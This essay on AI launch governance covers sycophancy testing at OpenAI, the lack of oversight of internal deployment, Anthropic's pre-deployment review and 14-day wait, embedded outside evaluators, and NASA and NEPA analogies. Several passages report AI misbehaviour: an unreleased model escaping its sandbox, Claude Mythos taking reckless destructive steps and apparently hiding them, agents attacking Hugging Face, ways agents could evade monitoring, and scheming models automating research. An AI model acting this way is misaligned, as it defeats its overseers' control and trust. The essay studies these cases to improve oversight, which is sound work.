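OpenAI announced its decision to remove the persuasion category and recorded it in a change log. But the decision meant that later models could launch without the framework requiring anyone to assess how persuasive they had become. Keeping the category probably wouldn't have caught the April update. Goldman and Kahn describe the concern about persuasion as mainly one of manipulation and propaganda, whereas the new GPT-4o agreed with whatever people already thought. The framework also covered incremental updates only if they brought an unexpectedly significant increase in capability,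 and a more flattering manner hardly counts as one.

### Launches since the promise to block

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI wrote that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to approve model behaviour explicitly for each one. This created the formal decision point that had been missing in April. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality would become grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good.

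The first big test was GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025. On a sycophancy scale where lower is better, GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. OpenAI had used sycophancy scores in training, so a good result on a similar test was unsurprising. Early trials with real users gave more useful evidence, with the prevalence of sycophancy falling by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

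OpenAI nevertheless released GPT-5 in August without measuring a related risk. The system card acknowledged that the company was still working out how to test for emotional dependency and mental distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that it finished tests for both in October and ran them on the August model. The model had given acceptable answers to 50.7% of the test conversations about emotional reliance and 27.3% of those about delusions, psychosis or mania. An updated version scored 97.6% and 92.6%. OpenAI had built the tests from cases that its models handled badly, so the low scores are weak evidence of how the August model handled ordinary conversations. But the people who approved its release could not have known how often it failed in these harder cases. In August, at least, OpenAI had told the public that the tests were missing.

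OpenAI then made both tests a standard part of its reviews. That October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" to all staff. He warned them of unprecedented competition and wrote that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to employees who saw the message. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

The next model, GPT-5.1, came out on 12 November, and OpenAI described its Instant version as more conversational. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that both versions did slightly worse than their immediate predecessors on the offline test of emotional reliance. Early data from real users pointed to a clear improvement for Thinking and, with low confidence, a decline for Instant. OpenAI launched both and promised to investigate further. Given the timing, the Code Orange may have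 influenced the launch, but reviewers under no pressure might also have accepted a slight decline. Outsiders can't judge how serious the decline was, partly because, as Willison complained, the document has "vanishingly little detail" about what these tests contain.

The tests have since improved. By April 2026, when OpenAI published its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), it was simulating long conversations in which a difficult user reacts to what the model writes, and checking all of the model's replies instead of only the last. This matters because harmful patterns may emerge only after many exchanges.

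A ChatGPT update in August 2026 did worse on this stricter test than the model it replaced. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the update, shows that acceptable replies fell from 96.7% to 90.1% in conversations about self-harm that OpenAI had made deliberately hard, so the share of unacceptable replies tripled. The score for emotional reliance also fell, from 98.9% to 96.1%, though OpenAI described the two models as largely comparable apart from self-harm. It released the update, saying that trials with real users had shown no increase in bad responses and that it would keep monitoring.

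As in April 2025, reassuring data from users outweighed a warning from another kind of test. The user data was better evidence this time because the trials looked for the harm itself rather than what people liked. But OpenAI had pointed out in the GPT-5.1 addendum that such harms are so rare, and A/B tests so small, that the results have wide margins of error. The update also had benefits, including about 60% fewer factual errors on difficult prompts, so launching it may have been right despite the decline. The system card mentions a "safety bar" for the model's behaviour but doesn't give the self-harm score that would have stopped the launch. It also has no section on sycophancy, so if OpenAI still tests for it before such updates, readers can't see the result.

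No poor score on one of these behaviour tests is publicly known to have delayed or stopped a launch, though some may have done so without the public learning of it. Before the April 2025 update, staff used intelligence and safety tests to narrow many candidate versions down to a handful, and outsiders would not have heard about the rejected ones.

The nearest public example is "adult mode", a planned ChatGPT feature for sexually explicit conversations, which OpenAI delayed in 2026. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues*, citing The Wall Street Journal, attributes the delay to safety advisers' objections and technical trouble. Experts had warned of emotional dependency, and the age-detection system had a 12% error rate. According to CIOL, OpenAI said it was prioritising personalisation and the wider ChatGPT experience. Neither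 explanation attributes the delay to a test of the model's behaviour.

OpenAI does, by contrast, track cybersecurity under its framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the company paused parts of its work on its Astra model in August 2026 over cyber risks, possibly the first time a leading developer had publicly slowed a model for that reason.

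### GPT-4o's removal and return

Silberling (2026) writes in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that OpenAI meant to retire GPT-4o when it released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Some users found the new model cold and felt that they had lost a friend. After the backlash, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back and kept it available until February 2026.

The promises of May 2025 covered launches, and the Preparedness Framework covers dangerous abilities, so neither required anyone to consider how a sudden withdrawal would affect people attached to a model. OpenAI had good reason to expect the problem. In 2024, outside testers of its new voice mode had told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when their work ended. A month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Their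 conversations had more emotional content and sometimes included pet names.

These facts make the withdrawal a plausible nondecision, but the evidence is weaker than for the missing sycophancy test, where OpenAI itself described the gap in its procedure. For the withdrawal, the published rules show only that nobody had to consider the effect on users, and staff may have discussed it anyway.

OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, whose sycophancy score was nearly three times that of GPT-5's main chat model. Offering it as an option was less risky than making it everyone's default, though the people keenest to choose it were probably among those most attached to it. If OpenAI counted the return as a launch, its new rule called for explicit approval of the model's behaviour, but the company has published no such approval. By October, clinicians working for OpenAI had found that GPT-5 gave 42% fewer undesirable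 answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about emotional reliance. OpenAI had by then begun rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models, but it kept offering GPT-4o for nearly four more months.

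## Use inside the company before public release

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to approve a model's behaviour at every launch, but this applied only once the company was ready to release a model to users. A developer's own staff and systems usually start using a model earlier, and they may give it more consequential work than most customers do. As of May 2026, Claude had written over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its internal repositories, according to Fudan University's summary of a company document. Engineers were merging about eight times as much code per quarter as two years earlier. Lines of code are a rough measure of output, but the figures suggest that the company relies heavily on its own models.

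A review tied to public release comes too late for work the model has already done inside the company, and it may examine a different version of the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that developers often keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for their own researchers. An internal model may also have permission to read the company's private code, change experimental code and start training runs. Tests of the public version, with its refusals and filters, reveal little about how a model behaves under those conditions. The timing matters most when the work is AI research. If a faulty model has helped to write the training code for its successor, withholding the faulty model from release won't repair the successor.

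Safety frameworks don't necessarily close this gap. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists what developers' policies have in common, including when developers must run tests, such as before deployment, and the conditions for halting deployment. If a developer takes "deployment" to mean release, its rules on deployment don't cover internal use, and by default its staff can start using a new model without anybody having approved it.

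### Apollo Research's warning

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) defined internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it, and argued that the governance of internal deployment "appears absent". Stix, Pistillo and colleagues wrote the report for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

Stix and colleagues concentrated on two dangers. The first is that a company might unknowingly automate its AI research with a scheming model, meaning one that covertly pursues goals its developers never intended. The model could gain access and computing resources as it worked, and might even replace some of the safety researchers whose job was to catch it. The second is that automated research could speed itself up, letting one company secretly pull far ahead of everyone else and gain power that democratic institutions can't check because they don't know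 about it. They also expected the leading companies to keep more of their best models to themselves for competitive reasons. Some models might then be used only inside a company and never undergo a release review.

These were scenarios, and Stix and colleagues acknowledged that no public evidence showed whether companies used internal systems with minimal scrutiny. There is now at least evidence that a model can cause serious trouble before its release. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused its frontier training efforts in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. A review scheduled for launch day would have come too late to prevent the escape, though the escape doesn't prove that the model was scheming.

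Most of the report's recommendations would make internal use more careful without settling who approves it. Companies would test for scheming before internal use, limit which staff could use the most capable systems and for what, and plan for emergencies with governments. They would also write system cards before internal use and share them with selected staff and government agencies. The proposal most relevant to nondecisions is an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, which would work with a technical team to supervise decisions about internal use. If the board had the power to refuse, internal use would require a formal decision, which the board could base on the early system card. But a researcher who expected the board to refuse, like the manager facing a cautious safety committee, might describe a new model as an unfinished experiment and start using it anyway.

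### What the law leaves out

Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts and found that "deploy" could usually cover more than public release. Kwon and Casper, however, found gaps in scope, timing and information in the main American and European rules on frontier AI as they stood in January 2026.

A proposed US federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has the clearest gap in scope. It directs evaluators to look for scheming and loss of control, but regulators could enforce it only against systems that a company releases, so a company that kept a dangerous model for its own use would face no penalty. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, appears to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use. It exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research and development, but a model that helps with research and also writes code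 for products would presumably not be exempt.

The timing gap exists because the laws provide for compliance checks at intervals, while companies continuously retrain internal systems and connect them to new tools. New York's RAISE Act, like California's SB 53, calls for quarterly summaries of internal use but doesn't define which changes require a new disclosure between summaries. A developer could file a summary, let a model start training runs a week later, and tell regulators nothing for almost three months.

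The gap in information is harder to close. Under the federal bill, regulators could demand a company's code, data and models, but they would first need to know which company to ask. Users, journalists and competitors notice faults in a public product, but only the company's staff are there to notice them in an internal one. New York requires developers to register, which identifies them but doesn't show what they are running. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time.

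They trace these gaps to habits inherited from product regulation, which assumes that a company finishes developing a product before anyone uses it and that the danger starts when it reaches the market. They hope governments will make such choices "deliberately rather than incidentally". On that account, the gaps are nondecisions in the broad sense. The study analyses legal texts, so it can show which duties a company might escape but not whether any company has escaped them.

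### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Some developers have begun to cover internal use in their own rules. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework covers important agents deployed only internally, if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. Google DeepMind said in September 2025 that it would extend its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that had reached its thresholds for dangerous capabilities in AI research. OpenAI still has to judge which agents are important enough to be covered, and Google DeepMind has to judge which deployments are large enough. Neither company seems to have published an account of how it approved a particular model for internal use.

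Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected partners, has a section on an "Alignment assessment before internal deployment". Alignment here means how well a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, a paper from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the assessment as a new 24-hour review before the company used the model more widely as an agent. After the review, Anthropic gave staff an early version on 24 February 2026. It published the system card on 7 April, so staff had been using versions of the model for six weeks before outsiders could read about the review.

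Anthropic called the review successful, which implies that the model could have failed and stayed out of use. The company was therefore now deciding whether to use the model internally, but it did so on limited evidence. As IST points out, Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, during monitored internal use. The company was worried about agents working for long periods with network access, which is hard to reproduce in a test, especially in a one-day review.

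The model's good record may have made its rare failures more dangerous. *Claude Mythos Preview system card*, an online post named after the document, reproduces a passage saying that Anthropic often gave the model more freedom and less supervision than its predecessors because it had found the model so reliable. On rare occasions the model took reckless steps to finish a difficult task, and earlier versions sometimes appeared to hide such steps. *Overview*, a wiki summary of the card, reports that the rate of destructive actions in tests fell from 25% to 0.8% over two generations of models. At those rates, a company would see as many destructive actions as before if it gave the newer model about 31 times as many comparable tasks.

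Anthropic also published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February, along with a Risk Report. The policy requires these reports to cover an internal model if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. It was therefore up to Anthropic to judge whether Mythos belonged in a report, much as Google had judged whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was still experimental.

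### The 14-day wait

The February review concerned whether staff should use Mythos at all. Whether a new model should help build its successor is a separate question, which matters only if the help is substantial. In the first weeks of internal use, people at Anthropic said that Mythos had made major research contributions on its own. According to the company's account, quoted in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, these claims did not hold up.

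By November the evidence had changed and outside pressure had grown. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarised a METR assessment which found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate. METR's estimates ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times, but it thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its stock market debut that month. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors.

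Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded on 30 November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Anthropic could still use the model for safety and security work during that time, as Parekh noted in *AI* (2026). The wording doesn't restrict other uses, such as writing code for products. Capabilities research also continues, using the best model already in service.

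Someone at Anthropic has to interpret the rule by judging when training has ended, whether the new model advances the frontier, and what a research project is for. A better way of detecting errors in a training run, for example, could make the next model both safer and more capable.

In the same essay, Amodei proposed a law requiring a longer waiting period and announced a delay in the next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The three measures end in different ways.

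| | Anthropic's 14-day wait | Waiting period proposed for law | Delay to the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to wait | Using the new model for capabilities research | The same, for models with significantly greater capabilities | The start of pretraining |
| Length | 14 days after training | Perhaps 60 to 90 days at first | At least six weeks, until January 2027 |
| Who can lengthen it | Anthropic | A qualified government agency | Anthropic |
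| How it ends | It expires; Anthropic has announced no approval step | It expires unless the agency has lengthened it | Anthropic has to be satisfied with its progress on safety and security |

Anthropic may increase the 14 days over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026). That would change the general rule, which is different from holding back one model because its tests look bad. Anthropic's managers could presumably also hold back a single model, since The Straits Times reports that the company has already delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. But under the rule as announced, somebody has to step in to stop the research use. If a worrying result arrives on day 12 and nobody acts on it, researchers can start using the model on day 15.

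The 14-day wait gives people time to decide whether to allow research use, but it can expire without anyone deciding. Anthropic could require a named person to approve research use at the end of the wait, so that the model would stay out of use if no one acted. When the tests were reassuring, approval would take almost no extra time. It would also leave a record of who had judged the model safe enough and on what evidence.

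The debate since the announcement has mostly been about how much the wait would delay AI progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimated this with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which produces wide ranges. In the model, keeping the 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress delayed the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A 60-to-90-day wait delayed the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

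*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's latest model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. It explained that the delay is short because researchers keep working with a model only slightly behind the new one. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) assumed that six more generations of Claude would lead to an AI that nobody could stop. Häggström considered the resulting total of 84 days, from six waits of 14 days, hopelessly inadequate.

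None of these estimates includes the chance that somebody finds a serious fault during the wait and extends the wait as a result. That chance may be the main benefit of a short wait, and it depends on what Anthropic does with the 14 days.

Another of Amodei's legislative proposals comes closer to forcing a decision. It would require companies to complete a risk assessment every time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and let the government block either step. Lifland supports both ideas, although he expects disputes over when to block a model. For now, Anthropic's own measures are voluntary. Amodei hopes "to formalize" them over time, but according to Parekh he presents them as experiments, so the company could end the wait on its own.

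### Where research ends and deployment begins

Developers have a good argument for using models early, because use reveals faults. In Mythos, for example, the behaviour that most worried Anthropic appeared when staff gave the model real work. If the company had kept staff from using the model until every test was complete, customers might have found those faults first.

Research and deployment are also hard to separate. Amodei points out that AI companies have for years used models to speed up calculations on their chips and to write code for filtering data. He calls this work mundane and places it at the opposite end of a spectrum from an AI that builds its own successor without human understanding. A rule that treated every use of a model in research as a deployment would require approval for thousands of ordinary tasks. Competition also makes delay a greater disadvantage. *Anthropic CEO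 reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Häggström replies that a company on course to destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its competitors do. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. They disagree about whether to do the research at all, and an approval step would not resolve that.

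Kwon and Casper offer a more practical distinction, in which a tool is in development while people are building it and becomes an internal deployment once it performs tasks and produces value for the company. By this test, a researcher who questions a half-trained model to check its progress is still developing it. A model that writes code for the company's working systems is deployed internally, even if researchers read its output. Many of the important cases will be clear under this test, though some cases will not.

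The argument from early faults also supports widening a model's use in stages more than it supports starting without approval. Stix and colleagues' tiers of access would let a few people try the model first, with limited permissions. This would not have caught every failure with Mythos, because some probably depended on the freedom staff gave it. A developer that wants to find such failures has to accept some risk, and somebody should decide how much risk to accept.

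The best time for that decision is probably when a model gains a significant new permission, such as changing important code without human review or starting a training run. Staff could then talk to a new model and test it without filling in a form. An older model would need fresh approval if somebody connected it to more powerful tools, whereas a review of new models alone would miss that change.

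## Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI: who may add a question

Anyone who decides whether to give a model a new permission relies on someone else's account of how it has behaved. At an AI company, that account usually comes from the company's own safety staff, who also write its public reports. Dario Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) that although Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

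Anthropic had made such a choice the month before. In the public version of its August Risk Report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version that METR had read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but omitted how close that estimate was to two.

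Amodei's remedy was the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. Anthropic committed to the idea in the same essay, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.

Such an assessor might have any of four powers: to see the company's evidence, to publish conclusions, to require the people who approve a release to answer a question, or to stop the release. Most of the argument since September has been about access and publication. But an assessor with full access and the right to publish may still only be able to report, months after a release, on a question that nobody had to answer before it.

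### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic gave them company equipment and desks. Amodei had described a broad job for evaluators. They would check whether a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished products.

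METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic can't veto them (Boero 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic likened the team to the examiners who work inside large banks. That comparison overstates the team's authority, since bank examiners represent a government that can give the bank orders.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the source of the estimate that progress there had roughly doubled in speed. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". For this assessment Anthropic could redact anything non-public, which seems broader than the narrow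 right it had described three weeks earlier.

METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers of the August Risk Report had no such list. Readers still can't check METR's interpretation of the hidden evidence, and METR writes that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

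METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give some idea of what a published objection achieves. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of the February report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report didn't adequately support it. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, so the criticism had some effect, though the report covered models already in use.

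The next review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review nearly four months after that date. If Anthropic's managers had been required to answer METR's doubt in July, they might have kept the same view, but they would have had to give reasons while the models were new.

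Anthropic also works with other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture, who get less access and more limited rights to publish. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic pays Accenture, but said when it announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture earns around $70 billion a year and is unlikely to depend on one client, but Faculty, the specialist business leading the work, might. METR says it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though some have given it free access to models and computing credits.

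### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI specified more closely what outsiders should examine. In September it published four areas and seven principles for its assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before anyone publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, each with its own subject.

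Apollo Research is studying whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. It has six people inside the company for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and may set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms, for a six-week review of the company's tests for deception and similar faults.

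| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Broad: safety practices, incidents, training and finished models | OpenAI agrees a subject with each assessor |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, records and staff |
| Publication | METR publishes without a company veto | Assessors publish, but Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction and delay | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for a delay |
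| Payment | METR's stated policy is to take none for evaluations | Transluce takes none; OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Route to those who approve releases | No formal right announced | Transluce can go to the Safety and Security Committee |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

Transluce says that its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to let them in, but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling a different pledge, the White House accord that leading developers signed.

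The critics' most telling complaint is that assessors have too little access to what employees say. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In April 2025, an assessor who could see all of OpenAI's launch tests but not the Slack channel about GPT-4o's flattery might never have learned that anyone was worried.

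Apollo's team may talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. It can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. Anthropic said much the same about standards in September. By 4 December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot in ways that might prevent Apollo from settling its main questions, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

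Two of Transluce's terms could nevertheless do a lot to prevent nondecisions. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce more access, but Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. A request that might otherwise be ignored therefore becomes public. Transluce will also give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. It can take disputes about access or redactions to the committee and, if that isn't enough, raise concerns with the committee directly.

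This is a better route to the people with authority than anything METR is publicly known to have at Anthropic. But the committee hasn't promised to reply, and the pilot runs from early December to mid-January regardless of what OpenAI launches during that time. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models also makes the committee the only outside audience for findings about the models the public knows least about.

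Outsiders can change a company's practice even if the company doesn't have to answer them. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes an exercise in which two researchers spent three weeks looking for ways OpenAI's agents could avoid its monitoring. When they began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs. It now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI had invited the researchers to look for this kind of gap, and outsiders may find it harder to change a company's practice by raising a question that the company didn't ask for and doesn't much want.

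### The photographs nobody took of Columbia

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 suggests that employee-like access may not be enough to get a question added, because the people with the question were employees and contractors of the space programme. On 16 January, 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle's left wing. Film of the launch showed the strike but not its effect. A group of engineers, the Debris Assessment Team, wanted the American military to photograph the wing in orbit.

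The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, traced three separate requests for images, which went to different managers by different routes. One manager's enquiry reached the Department of Defense. On 22 January Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team in charge of the flight, asked colleagues whether anyone had a formal requirement for the pictures. Her enquiries did not reach the engineers who wanted the images. Nobody she asked had a requirement, and NASA called off the request.

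The engineers took this as a refusal. Rodney Rocha, the team's co-chair, wrote an email calling the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, and later said he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command. The engineers needed evidence of damage to get the pictures that would show whether there was any. The board observed that they found themselves "having to prove that the situation was unsafe", when NASA's usual rule was to prove that it was safe.

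Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. The pictures might not have shown the hole in the wing. But NASA's analysis for the board found that, if managers had learned of the damage early in the flight, a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been challenging but feasible.

Ham decided whether a requirement existed, so this was not a pure nondecision. But nobody with the authority to order a closer look at the wing ever ruled on whether it needed one. The engineers could see the evidence, talk to their managers, and even start a request, but no procedure obliged a manager to tell them yes or no, with reasons, before reentry.

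### What NASA changed

NASA afterwards set up technical authorities, who are senior engineers and safety officials funded and managed separately from the projects they check. Its project management rules also created a formal dissent process. Someone who disagrees with a decision can accept it anyway or ask for a higher ruling. If they ask for a ruling, the two sides jointly write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. The document goes to the next level of management, with notice to the level above that. The dissenter receives the decision and can appeal, ultimately to NASA's administrator.

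The procedure guarantees an answer but doesn't change who decides whether to launch, as a 2006 flight of the shuttle Discovery shows. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded that they were against launching because more foam might come off the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station and wait for rescue. The two officials accepted this and didn't appeal.

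Discovery returned safely, which doesn't prove Griffin was right, since even risky launches usually succeed. But he had to face the objection before the launch, and everyone knew who had taken the risk and why.

In February 2009, managers sided with the doubters and postponed a shuttle launch after a review that lasted more than 13 hours. A valve had broken on the previous flight, and engineers couldn't say how dangerous another failure would be. The shuttle flew in March after further tests. NASA has since taught the episode as a case study, so it is hardly a random example. We can't tell from either case how many engineers after 2003 still wrote an email like Rocha's and didn't send it.

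### Employees who object

AI companies have mostly treated internal dissent as a matter of whistleblowing. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with their boards, regulators and suitable outside experts. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has given staff an anonymous way to report possible breaches of it. California law now protects some employees who report serious dangers.

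These channels work better for reporting violations than omissions. OpenAI broke no rule about testing when it launched its flattering update without a sycophancy test, so an employee would have had trouble finding a breach to report. A NASA-style dissent doesn't require a breach, so disagreement from a member of the Model Behavior team would have been enough.

Embedded evaluators could give employees someone else to raise concerns with, but OpenAI's terms make that difficult. NPR reported that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who worries about the company's reaction probably won't write. OpenAI had also recently fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for two outside groups investigating an incident in which OpenAI's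 agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. NPR's report doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed them, but their colleagues may become more careful whatever the reason.

### Objections to giving outsiders more power

Every additional person who can read a company's secrets increases the risk of a leak. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, when they tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had mistakenly left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses. This risk is a serious reason to limit what assessors can copy or take home, but a much weaker reason to stop them from asking a question, which requires no further access.

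Capture, where an evaluator becomes too close to the company to judge it freely, is harder to guard against. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too small and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those people. Gyges thinks METR might have to withdraw under the standards of financial auditing.

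However, METR said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and that the company's models might have crossed a threshold earlier than it thought. A captured evaluator would probably have kept quiet about both. Still, METR agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk each time, so nobody has yet seen what happens when they disagree about it.

If evaluators could stop releases, staff would have a reason to be guarded with them, as the manager in the earlier example was with a cautious committee. Executives might also start to treat the absence of a veto as approval. Anthropic insists that evaluators don't reduce its own accountability, but it would be harder to hold the company to that if someone else made the final decision.

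It is also unclear what standard an assessor would apply in using a veto. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that companies don't yet make structured safety claims that an auditor could verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A veto would therefore rest largely on the assessor's private judgement. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a strong case for giving outsiders access well before a model is finished, but early access doesn't settle who should decide what to do about the problems they find.

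Giving the assessors a right to an answer would avoid most of these difficulties. Before a launch or a major new internal permission, they could submit a few written questions, which a named executive would have to answer before the company went ahead. "We think this is too minor to test" would be an acceptable answer. The assessors could publish that they had asked and whether they got a reply, even if the company redacted the contents. Limiting the number of questions would keep an overcautious assessor from holding up a launch.

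Answering an evaluator's added question would usually take an executive a few hours, and longer when nobody knows the answer. In April 2025, one question might have been enough: how much does this version flatter people, and how do you know?

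## Environmental impact statements: what a compulsory record achieves

Since 1 January 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required American federal agencies to describe in writing the likely environmental harm of a proposal, and the alternatives, before they do things like license a power station or let a company build a ski resort in a national forest. The agency may then go ahead despite the harm. NEPA is the longest-running test of an action-forcing procedure, a rule that stops an organisation from acting until it has recorded a decision and its reasons.

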